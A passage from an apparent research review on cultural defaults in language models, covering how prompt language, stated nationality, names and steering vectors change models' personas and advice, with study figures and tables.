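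A t near 0 therefore means only that the default is not Saudi-like. The test included no third nationality, so a default that resembled JEV's version of a Canadian, a Dutch person or a Brazilian might also have scored near 0.08.

The result changed with the wording of the request, and the wordings differed in whether they tested the bare model or an unspecified persona. The researchers sent each question to JEV in eight ways. The 0.08 comes from a request that had a field for the respondent, filled in with "not described", and told JEV to answer as that respondent would, which tests a persona of unstated nationality. Another version told JEV to answer the question, which tests the bare model. A third referred to the respondent in the third person, gave the description as "not available", and asked which answer the respondent would choose.

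| What the request said about the respondent | Position, English | Distance from line | Position, Arabic | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (bare model) | −0.25 | 36.3 | 0.02 | 28.0 |
| Respondent "not described" | 0.08 | 61.0 | 0.06 | 54.3 |
| Third person, description "not available" | 0.13 | 47.5 | 0.53 | 40.6 |

A negative position lies beyond the American end, away from the Saudi personas. The other five versions, all variations on the bare request, ranged from −0.26 to −0.04 in English and from −0.08 to 0.03 in Arabic. In both languages, JEV's answers leaned less towards the American end whenever the request mentioned an unknown respondent. The differences are mostly small and come from a single model, but they are a reason not to treat a bare model's answers as those of an unspecified person.

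The third-person request in Arabic is the one clear exception to the American lean. It put the undescribed respondent about halfway, 50.1 points from the American personas and 48.3 from the Saudi ones. The same request in English gave 0.13 and the bare request in Arabic gave 0.02, both on the American side, so neither the language nor the third person was enough alone. The halfway result is less striking than it sounds because the American and Saudi personas were only 55.7 points apart in this version, compared with 92.0 for the bare request in Arabic. The undescribed respondent was also 40.6 points from the line between them, so it was not a blend of the two.

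*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) made a similar comparison using written replies. Five models responded in social situations where one person has more power than the other, with and without a description of the people involved. The study measured how much each description changed the wording of the reply. Replies without a description were most similar to those for people described as middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, politically centrist and atheist.

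This result fits a secular, Western default, but "native-born" doesn't specify a country, and a Swede, a Pole and an Ohioan could all match the list. A description may also change a reply very little because it gives the model nothing to write about. For example, "average-looking" was on the list, but few replies would refer to looks. The result is therefore better evidence about atheism, which a reply could plausibly reflect, than about traits people seldom mention.

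### Which countries do models choose?

A model asked to invent a person may also have to name that person's country. Greco and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20B to give each of the 93,312 people it invented a country or region that was "plausible given the cultural profile". The table compares some of its choices with each country's approximate share of the world's population.

| Country | Share of invented people | Share of world population | Ratio |
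|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 3.54% | 0.13% | 27 |
| Netherlands | 4.39% | 0.22% | 20 |
| Poland | 8.65% | 0.46% | 19 |
| United States | 17.53% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| Mexico | 6.13% | 1.6% | 3.8 |
| Brazil | 3.71% | 2.6% | 1.4 |
| India | 3.34% | 17.8% | 0.19 |
| Bangladesh | 0.14% | 2.1% | 0.07 |
| China | 0.23% | 17.2% | 0.01 |

Relative to population, the model invented many more people from several European countries than from the United States. About 23% of the invented people came from the core English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand), which is well above those countries' share of the world's population but still a minority. China has about one-sixth of the world's population but accounted for only roughly 215 of the 93,312 invented people.

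The prompt fixed each person's values, so these shares don't show what gpt-oss-20B would choose if the values were left open. The researchers used every combination of ten attributes with two to four levels each, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 93,312 people. Every level of an attribute therefore occurs equally often. Half of the people regard religion as not very important or not at all important, and half think that most people can be trusted. Sweden and the Netherlands are obvious choices for someone who is trusting and not religious, which may be why they rank so high.

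The fixed values explain the shortage of Chinese personas less well. The Confucian region is on the secular side of the map, so Chinese should have been a plausible nationality for many of the non-religious half. Japanese personas were also rare, at under 0.8%.

"Plausible" can also refer either to the country where a profile is most typical or to the country that a person with that profile is most likely to come from. Suppose that 30% of Swedes and 3% of Indians fit some profile (again invented figures). The profile is far more typical of Sweden, but about 3 million Swedes and 44 million Indians would fit it, so a person with that profile would be roughly 14 times as likely to be Indian as Swedish. If the model chooses the country where a profile is typical, it will neglect the minorities of large countries, who can outnumber the majorities of small ones. The prompt allowed either meaning,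 so this choice would be a reasonable response to the instruction as well as a source of skew. Greco and colleagues caution that the link between values and countries comes from the model and may reflect its training.

They repeated the work with two other small models. When each invented person had to report a continent, a type of area and a level of education, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-9B most often produced tertiary-educated Europeans living in cities, while Llama 3.1-8B most often produced North Americans of the same description. Qwen3.5-9B comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the Western default here isn't limited to American models.

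The education default also appears here. Education level was not one of the ten attributes, yet gpt-oss-20B's five largest groups, which made up 75% of the people, all had a tertiary education. Almost 99% of the people were in their thirties or forties, and the most common field of work was education and academia, at 21%.

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) did not fix the personas' values and found a much stronger American default. The team gave five models the answers to a 24-question personality test and asked each model to imagine the person who gave them, including the person's location, race and religious belief. The test asks, for example, whether the respondent tends to keep in the background at social occasions. The team used 826 sets of answers, which GPT-4o had generated for an earlier study, and ran them all ten times per model.

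Most of the people lived in large American cities such as Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and London was the only exception. All of Llama 3.2-3B's people were White, as were about 99% of GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1-70B's, 89% of GPT-3.5's and 62% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Most of Claude's other people were Asian. On average, less than 1% of each model's people were Black, compared with about one in eight Americans, so the personas don't reflect the US population. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude made most people agnostic, while the two Llama models made most of them Christian, and none of the models produced anyone Muslim or Jewish.

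When Amidei and colleagues altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, the share of Claude's personas who were White fell from 62% to 6%. Across the models, however, the personas still tended to live in American cities, now mostly in the West and South.

Several things could explain the contrast with gpt-oss-20B, which put fewer than one in five people in the United States. Amidei and colleagues tested older models, and their prompt asked for "race", a category more common on American forms than on most others, which could have suggested the United States. The most likely reason, though, is that a profile of values gives a model a basis for choosing between Sweden and Mexico, and shyness does not. Without that basis, the models may have chosen the most probable place every time, in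 which case a slight preference for American cities would be enough to make the population almost entirely American.

### Names, and what they reveal

Such repeated choices can become narrow in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. The characters' names clustered around a few, such as Elara and Elias. With ordinary prompts, there was on average a 7.3% chance that two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found only 71 different first names in nearly 20,000 stories. Two thirds of the stories contained some combination of "Elias", "lighthouse" and "keeper".

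These details are weak evidence of nationality. Elias is used from Sweden to Lebanon, Elara comes from Greek mythology, and a lighthouse could stand on almost any coast. Many characters' names don't belong to a particular country. Mozo Quesada and colleagues looked names up in civil registers and found only 42% to 69% of them, depending on the language, when they used their own method for making names more varied. The share was similar without the method. Models may base their default characters more on other stories than on any real population.

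When a task involves a real population, the names models invent can match that population's fairly closely. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined the academic authors that three models make up when someone asks who wrote a paper. It used a classifier to sort their surnames into 12 groups and compared the result with the surnames in a collection of 1.9 million papers. English or Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among the invented authors as among the real ones. Korean names were also overrepresented, at 1.4 to 1.8 times their real share, as were Japanese names, at 1.4 to 1.6 times. The overall mismatch was small, at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1. However, people who publish academic papers are not representative of the world's population, so names that closely match theirs could still be far from the world's mix.

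Results also differ when the prompt invites a varied cast. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, asked three models for stories about workers in 25 American occupational groups. They requested 24 stories at a time and said that the characters should have an ethnicity and a gender. The models responded with labels such as "Korean-American" and "White Canadian", and when the team asked GPT-4 Turbo about the mix, its reply described an attempt at broad representation. These results are weak evidence of whom the model would produce for a user who wants one accountant and doesn't mention ethnicity.

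A fuller biography may not weaken the default if the model writes it. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) used six open models to generate about a million personas and tested them on more than 500 questions. The more of a persona's description the model had written, the more skewed the persona's opinions became. In a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election, the Democrats won every state with one type of model-written persona. This skew was political and the setting was American, so the effect on national values could be different. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an accountant with a model-written childhood, family and home town will show less of the model's default than an accountant with no biography.

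## Does the language of the prompt supply the missing nationality?

A user who asks for "an accountant" in Turkish gives the model a hint about where the accountant lives. Most people who write in Turkish live in Turkey, so a Turkish accountant would be a sensible guess. Researchers disagree about whether models make that guess. Some have found that changing the language of the prompt changes a model's answers in ways that fit the speakers' culture. Others have found that the effect is weak, or that the answers often shift towards the wrong culture.

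The studies did not all measure the same thing. A model's answers can change with the language of the prompt without getting closer to those of any group of people. They can also get closer to the answers of people in Turkey but still be more like those of Americans.

### Changes between English and Chinese

In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. When the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with relatives or colleagues, the circles overlapped more in Chinese than in English. When they explained people's behaviour, they gave more weight to the situation in Chinese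 and to personality in English. In Chinese they were also more likely to reject the conclusion that cigarettes are healthy, even though it follows from the premises that cigarettes are made of plants and that everything made of plants is healthy.

Psychologists associate the Chinese pattern with East Asia and the English one with the West. The difference carried over to practical advice. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT leaned towards an insurance slogan about the family's future when prompted in Chinese and one about the customer's own future when prompted in English.

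Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards are hard to apply to a model. An effect size is usually the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. In a study of people, the spread reflects how much individuals differ, but across 100 runs of one model it reflects only the randomness in its replies, so a small difference can count as a large effect. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, for example, ChatGPT-4o rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81.2 when the key message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese. The nine-point gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which would be very large in a study of people.

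That experiment also varied the country of the person described, and the results suggest that language and country are not interchangeable cues. The model rated the person's depression slightly lower when the message was in Chinese than in English (66.7 against 68.2), but slightly higher when the person lived in China than in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). The model may have treated the language as a cue about who was judging and the country as a cue about who was being judged.

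Lu, Song and Zhang compared the models' answers in Chinese with their answers in English, but did not compare either set with survey answers from China or the United States. Their study therefore shows that the answers shifted in the direction cultural psychology would predict, but not how closely they matched real people's answers. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) also found that the same model can express different values in Chinese and English, while staying fairly consistent within each language.

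Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tried to reproduce Lu, Song and Zhang's results with eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5. The original team had not released its questions, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 of their own for each of four tests. They concluded that language had a minimal effect and that no model showed a consistent cultural tendency across the tests. The effect was not quite zero, though, since seven of the 32 comparisons between the languages (one per model on each test) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two.

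Their study does not conclusively refute the earlier results, because they also set the temperature to zero and made the models give reasons, and either change could have weakened the effect. One of the four tests told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, so it could not show how language affects responses when no nationality is given. In a further test with the original circles, only ERNIE's choices differed between languages. The results from GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 may well be real, but they poorly predict how other models will behave.

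### Do the answers move towards the speakers' own?

Early comparisons with survey data found little evidence that the language of the prompt supplies a nationality. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) gave four models personas with a social class, region, sex, age and education, and compared their answers in Arabic and English with those of survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. According to the review in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), all four models matched the Americans better, and the language of the prompt did not consistently improve the match. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found that translating their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring their model's answers closer to those of speakers of those languages.

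Liu and colleagues obtained much more favourable results. They had eight models predict people's answers to survey questions, first in English and then in the language of the country concerned, for ten countries and eight languages. Averaged over the models, switching from English to Chinese raised the match with people in China from 0.812 to 0.837, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Switching to German raised the match with people in Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. Telling the model in English to pretend to be from the country worked about equally well, giving 0.836 for China and 0.861 for Germany. Doing both gave 0.859 and 0.877, an improvement nearly as large as the sum of the two separate gains.

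The gains are small in absolute terms. On a question with four options, the improvement for China is equivalent to moving about 7% of the predicted answers by one option. The paper reports that language helped in over 82% of 240 cases, but that figure counts any improvement, however slight, and in two thirds of the cases the prompt had already named the country. The results for China and Germany include 16 cases with no country named, and language helped in 15 of them.

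The exception was GPT-5 in German, where the match score fell slightly, from 0.883 to 0.880. Naming a country also affected GPT-5's score much more than changing the language did. For China, writing the prompt in Chinese raised the score from 0.835 to 0.860, while naming the country in English raised it to 0.895. Once the prompt named China, switching to Chinese added only 0.003.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (final version July 2026), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested whether the language of the prompt changes the answers of a persona with no stated nationality. They put 63 questions, 24 from the VSM 2013 and 39 from the WVS, to ten models in 11 languages, and paired each language with one country. One version of the prompt asked the model to reply "from the perspective of a human". Two others named a nationality, such as Turkish, either in English or in the country's own language. The researchers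 also asked the questions with no persona but excluded those answers from the comparison because the models kept switching between answering as a person and as an AI. For example, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any.

Changing the language of the prompt moved the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but most of that movement was unrelated to how the countries differ. On the WVS questions, the answers varied almost as much between the 11 languages as between the 11 nationalities named in English, and on the VSM questions they varied more between languages. For each question, the team checked whether the model gave its higher answers for the countries where people gave higher answers, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. With language as the only cue,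 the average correlation was 0.23 on the WVS questions and 0.10 on the six VSM indices. With the nationality named in English, it was 0.44 and 0.53. Using both cues gave 0.38 and 0.28, lower than naming the nationality in English alone.

A second comparison in the same study gives more support to the idea that the prompt's language supplies the missing nationality. For each country, it measures how well the model's pattern of answers to 23 of the WVS questions correlates with the pattern among people there. The table shows the averages across models for six of the countries.

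| Country | English, "a human" | Own language, "a human" | English, nationality named | Own language, nationality named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

In this study, when the persona is just "a human", prompting in a country's own language usually works better than prompting in English. This was true for eight of the ten countries whose language isn't English, all but Germany and Russia, with an average gain of about 0.09. This matches Liu and colleagues' findings, but the results differ when the prompt also states a nationality. Prompting in Chinese added to the effect of a stated Chinese nationality in both studies, while prompting in German added to the effect of a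 stated German nationality only in Liu and colleagues' study.

If a language told the model which country to represent, people in each country should match the answers in their own language best. They did so for only three of the 11 countries: Egypt, the Netherlands and the United States. The answers that best matched Germans were the ones in Dutch. For Indians and Turks the best match was in Arabic, for Japanese people in Chinese, and for Russians in Hindi. Languages such as Arabic and Hindi seem to move a model away from its usual answers in a direction that several non-Western countries share, without pointing to any one of them. (A stated nationality was not always precise either. People in India matched the English-language persona meant for Egypt, at 0.57, far better than the Indian one.)

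The language of the prompt was a better cue on some subjects than on others. With language as the only cue, the correlation between countries was 0.55 for the importance of religion and 0.62 for whether casual sex is justifiable. But on homosexuality, the models gave tolerant answers in nearly every language, even though people's answers varied more between countries on that question than on any other WVS question in the study.

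Some of the apparent success may come from the wording of the surveys. The German version of the question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which sounds less innocent than the English. Only a model that answers in German is answering the same question that Germans answered. That alone could move its answers towards theirs, even if the model did not associate the language with Germany.

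### Closer to the speakers, but closer still to Americans

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, and the language was the only clue to where the people lived. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the six models, then labelled each imaginary respondent as for or against, and the team correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share among real survey respondents.

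In Dutch, five of the six models produced people who resembled Americans more than they resembled the Dutch. Three did the same in Danish, and none did in Portuguese, where the comparison was with Portugal and Brazil. Even the best correlations were only around 0.4. The models also gave inconsistent answers when asked about the same topic again, so some of the mismatch is noise rather than an American tilt. Better language skills did not reliably help. Google's Gemma models matched people better in all four languages when their language skills were stronger, but OpenAI's models with stronger skills matched people worse in Dutch.

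These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who asked whether a model matches Germans better when prompted in German than in English. Rystrøm and colleagues asked whether a model prompted in Dutch matches the Dutch better than it matches Americans. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data for Turkey show. The model's "human" started out much closer to Americans, and switching from English to Turkish raised its correlation with people in Turkey only from 0.08 to 0.28. The Turkish answers still correlated at 0.69 with those of Americans.

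Prompting a model in a country's language can still leave it far from that country's culture, even when the language has abundant text. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, prompts in simplified Chinese did not bring GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-V3.1 within the study's threshold for even a soft alignment with China, although both DeepSeek models are Chinese. The Chinese prompts worked better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

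### Separating the language from the country

The language of a prompt and a mention of the user's country often occur together, as when someone writes in Hindi and mentions living in Delhi. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) separated them by writing four versions of each prompt, in English or the user's own language and with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". The prompts described ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and an eldest child offered a job abroad while ageing parents need help. Each prompt ended with "What should I do?"

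The study tests the advice models give to users, not the values they give to personas. Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Their scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and no human checked them. Both models were also given the user's country, which may have influenced their scores.

When the prompt stated the country, changing the language affected each model differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the user's own language than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, but the difference was not statistically significant. These shifts are small on a five-point scale, and they nearly cancel out when averaged across the three models. Prompting in the local language therefore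 did not make the advice more local in all three models.

That comparison shows what language adds when the user has already named a country. When the user did not name one, the language of the prompt barely distinguished between countries. Average scores in Chinese, Russian, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish, German and Japanese fell between 3.90 and 4.10, and only Hindi stood apart, at 3.15. When the same users wrote in English and named their country in a short sentence, the scores for those seven countries ranged more widely, from 3.50 for China, Mexico and Japan to 4.40 for Germany.

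A model's advice can vary more between countries without becoming more accurate. Japanese respondents gave the most individualist survey answers of the ten countries, so a model that made its advice less individualist for Japanese users was moving away from their views. The translations are another weakness, because they came from Google Translate and nobody checked whether phrases about family duty were as strong in translation.

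### One language, many countries

Most of these studies chose languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Japanese, Danish or Dutch. Liu and colleagues used only countries where the WVS had interviewed people in a single language, which ruled out places like Singapore. These choices make the results easier to interpret, but they mean the studies tested language where it most clearly indicates nationality.

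Spanish is a much weaker clue to where a person is from. A Spanish-speaking accountant could equally be from Spain or Mexico. The WVS covers 12 Spanish-speaking countries, of which Liu and colleagues picked Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. A question in Spanish that names no country is essentially the same prompt in all three. The model has no basis for giving one user an Argentine answer and another a Chilean one, so its answers can match all three countries only as far as the countries agree.

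Arabic has the same problem. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had to compare answers in Arabic with those of Egyptians on one questionnaire and with a pooled score for the Arab countries on the other. Even a model that responded perfectly to the language could not have determined from it which of these groups the researchers would use for comparison.

English gives the weakest hint of nationality, because many people use it in countries where most people have a different first language. It is Nigeria's official language and the language of the WVS interviews there, so Jeripity Venkata could not separate language from country for Nigerian users. A Nigerian who asks about an arranged marriage without naming the country sends the same words as an American. Across all ten dilemmas, the advice to Nigerian users who did not name their country averaged 4.17. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average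 to about 3.8, still far above 1.94, the study's overall score for Nigeria based on its survey answers.

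## Do models know other cultures, and which cues bring that knowledge out?

A model that gives a Turkish-speaking accountant American habits may have learned too little about Turkey, or it may have learned enough but not used that knowledge. More training data about Turkey would help in the first case, and a better prompt might be enough in the second.

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". The model knew the Japanese answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to bring it out.

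### Hinting at a country and stating it

Veselovsky and colleagues call this difference the explicit-implicit localization gap. To measure it, they wrote questions with two possible answers, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. For example, "Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?" offers rakı and whiskey. They asked each question in English and in the local language, both with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The gap compares two of these four versions:

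gap = share of local answers in English with the country stated − share of local answers in the local language with no country stated

Across seven models, the gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. In Bengali, it reached 68 points for Aya-8B, a model designed to be multilingual. The gap was smaller for larger models, at 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

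The benefit of stating the country depended heavily on the type of question, as these results for Gemma 2 9B show.

| Type of question | Local answers, no country stated | Local answers, country stated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city do I most likely live in? | 42.6% | 100% | 57.4 |
| Which name is most likely mine? | 60.7% | 90.9% | 30.2 |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 78.6% | 22.9 |
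| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75.2% | 86.0% | 10.8 |

The city and name questions require the model to guess facts about the user that it can't know without context. When the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions, which seems reasonable. On CulturalBench, which mostly covers customs, stating the country added only 11 points. The overall gap therefore overstates how much cultural knowledge the models leave unused. The two-option format is also an easy test of knowledge, since a model only has to recognise that rakı is more Turkish than whiskey.

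The gap also mixes the effects of the missing country and weak language skills, because it compares English prompts with prompts in the local language. A model with poor Bengali will do badly on Bengali questions about anything. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects in roughly 80 models and 13 locales by adding questions unrelated to culture. Suppose that switching from English to the local language lowers a model's score by 15 points on general questions but only 5 points on questions about local culture (invented figures). The local language has then improved the model's access to local knowledge by 10 points, but the score still falls because the loss from weak language skills is larger. The study found such an advantage in nearly all settings.

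When the models failed to give local answers, they did not always give American ones instead. With English prompts and no stated country, Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a version with five options, one from each of five countries, it chose the American one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Stating that the user lived in the United States raised this to 85%. Asked in English for "a local dish", the same model gave a recipe for a Tuscan bread soup. Its default on these questions was close to a random guess, whereas other studies found a fairly consistent Western tilt in survey answers.

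### A dish or a city instead of a country

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested a subtler cue, a single local word placed before the question. The word named a dish, a currency, a city or an object. For Turkey, the words were baklava, lira, Istanbul and nazar (an amulet against the evil eye). With this cue, the gap shrank sharply in every model and language.

The word was added to a prompt already in the local language, so the result reflects both cues together. Some of the improvement also came from questions that the added word made too easy, such as "Istanbul" when the question asks whether the user lives in Chicago or Istanbul. The published comparison pools the four kinds of word, so it doesn't show whether a dish works as well as a city. Still, it suggests that a model may treat an accountant as Turkish because the prompt mentions baklava, which people also eat in many other countries.

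### Finding the country inside the model

Language models process text in a series of layers, of which Gemma 2 9B has 42. After each layer, every word (or piece of a word) has its own long list of numbers, which the next layer uses. Veselovsky and colleagues used a technique called activation patching to find the layers where information about the country affects the answer. It works as follows:

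1. Give the model a question in Russian about which name is common "here", with the options A for George and B for Sergey. Save the list of numbers for the last word after one layer, such as layer 25.
2. Give the model the same question in English, with the options 1 for George and 2 for Sergey. When it reaches layer 25, replace the last word's numbers with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish, and see which option it picks.

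Without patching, the model answers 1, for George. If it still answers 1 with patching, the saved numbers made no difference. If it answers B, they carried over the finished answer from the Russian prompt. If it answers 2, they seem to have carried over the Russian setting, which the model then used to choose from the English list.

Numbers from early layers had little effect, and numbers from late layers usually carried over the finished answer. With numbers from about layer 23 to layer 30, the patched model often chose the local name from the English list. The same layers mattered when the saved numbers came from a prompt that stated the country, and the effect was stronger. This suggests that the model handles both cues similarly but that language is the weaker cue. However, the paper's example lists the names in the same order in both prompts, so the saved numbers might sometimes have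 carried over "the second option" instead of "Russian".

The researchers then tried to produce local answers by changing the numbers directly, with a steering vector. To make one for Turkey, they ran the model on many questions with "I live in Turkey" and on the same questions without it. They averaged the last word's numbers in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The content of the questions largely cancels out, which leaves the effect of the added sentence. They then added this difference to the model's numbers while it answered a question that named no country:

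new numbers = old numbers + α × (average with the country − average without it)

Here α sets the strength. If one of the numbers averages 0.9 with the country and 0.4 without it, the difference is 0.5, so setting α to 2 adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to that number.

Steering Gemma 2 9B with the Turkish vector raised its share of Turkish answers from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt stated the country. A vector made from English prompts did about as well as one made from Turkish prompts, so the effect does not depend on a particular language.

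The vectors also transferred between tasks, but unevenly. Vectors made only from the name questions raised the share of local answers from 43% to 67% on the city questions, but only from 75% to 77% on CulturalBench. They seem to have been better at signaling the user's location to the model than at improving its answers about customs.

The researchers also looked for a universal vector that would steer a model towards whichever culture the prompt's language suggests. They averaged the vectors for the other four countries and applied the result to Turkish prompts, which produced 68% Turkish answers, almost as many as Turkey's own vector. But with only two options, a vector can succeed just by steering the model away from the American one. In the version with five options, the averaged vector raised the share of Turkish answers from 29% to 44%, while Turkey's own vector raised it to 53% and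 stating the country raised it to 84%. The vectors therefore do more than steer the model away from American answers, but they are much less effective than stating the country. France's own vector raised the share of French answers only from 23% to 31%.

Steering could also produce answers from the wrong country. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance, the vector for Turkey produced the dabke, which comes from the Levant, and the vector for Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in India. The vector for Russia produced a recipe for Ukrainian borscht. Like prompts in Arabic or Hindi, the vectors sometimes identified a broad region better than a specific country.

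### Later work on steering

The seven models in that study date from 2024, and much of the later work on steering uses the same ones. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This tool breaks a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One feature, shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, responded to olives and olive oil. The team identified the features that best distinguished 22 countries and regions, then compared them with the features active in the models' own writing. When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of Gemma 2 9B's responses were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom.

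This looks more Anglophone than the same model's near-random choices in the five-option test, but the tasks were different. Khanuja and colleagues used creative writing prompts, such as a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars, and compared patterns inside the model instead of explicit choices. A story can have American or British features without being set in either country.

The team then steered responses by strengthening the features typical of a chosen country. Two other language models compared these responses with responses to prompts that stated the country ("I am from ..."). They judged the steered responses more faithful to the country's culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. The comparison favored steering, because the team had chosen the steering strength for each country so that steered responses would score higher on culture than responses to a stated country.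 It is also unclear whether adding Thai cultural features to a story about an astronaut improves the story.

The results of steering varied by country. For Thailand, steering won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3, which suggests that the model had knowledge about Thailand that it wasn't using. For Egypt, steering won 5 and lost 11. When the team also stated the country, the combination won 13 and lost 5 for Egypt. The vector may have pointed the model towards Egypt only when the country was named, but the team could not explain why.

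*YaPO* (2026) reports that simple averaged vectors can work for short answers but widen the explicit-implicit gap in long ones. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) made its vectors from text in different languages, so countries that share a language could get the same vector.

### Recognising the user's country without adapting to it

Newer models can often identify a user's country from a small detail, but they don't always adapt their answers to it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement. They wrote conversations between a chatbot and users from ten countries, with details such as a French shop (Fnac) or phone number. Each conversation ended with a question about an image, such as what temperature a thermometer showed. The researchers checked whether the model used the right unit for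 the user, for example Celsius for someone in France, and separately tested whether it could name the user's country.

With no cues, the models almost never identified the country. One cue raised their accuracy to around 80%, and two made it nearly perfect. Their accuracy at choosing units started between 30% and 60%, when they could guess a plausible unit from the image alone, and improved much more slowly. Stating the country narrowed the gap between the two tests for every model family except Llama. The models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL.

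Missing knowledge explains little of this failure in the larger models. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger ones chose the right units about as reliably as they identified the country. Smaller models also improved but still fell short. A model can apparently infer that the user is French and contain the information that France uses Celsius, but fail to connect the two unless the prompt tells it to.

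The defaults in this study also did not all match a single country. When the conversation gave no clue to the country, the models most often said that it was unknown. When they guessed, they usually chose the United States, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 94% of the time. They mostly gave prices in dollars but measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use.

These tests cover facts and conventions. *Location Not Found* (2026) also covers factual questions, but not values or moral norms. A model can choose the right unit for France without knowing how French people feel about religion or how much they disagree about it.

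### Names

Names are a common cue because users often reveal them without meaning to say anything about their culture, for example when asking for help with an email. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested what models infer from 900 first names from 30 countries. They introduced themselves to each model with "My name is" and one of the names, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether the suggestions favoured the culture the name came from.

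Japanese and Korean names had strong effects in some models, while Swedish, Swiss and Canadian names had little effect or reduced the share of suggestions from those countries. On average, names raised the share of answers that favoured the name's culture from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions.

Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, compared names directly with stated nationalities, using questions about which of two people fits a stereotype. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". One side of the comparison used labels such as "the Indian family", and the other used names, such as "Santhosh's family".

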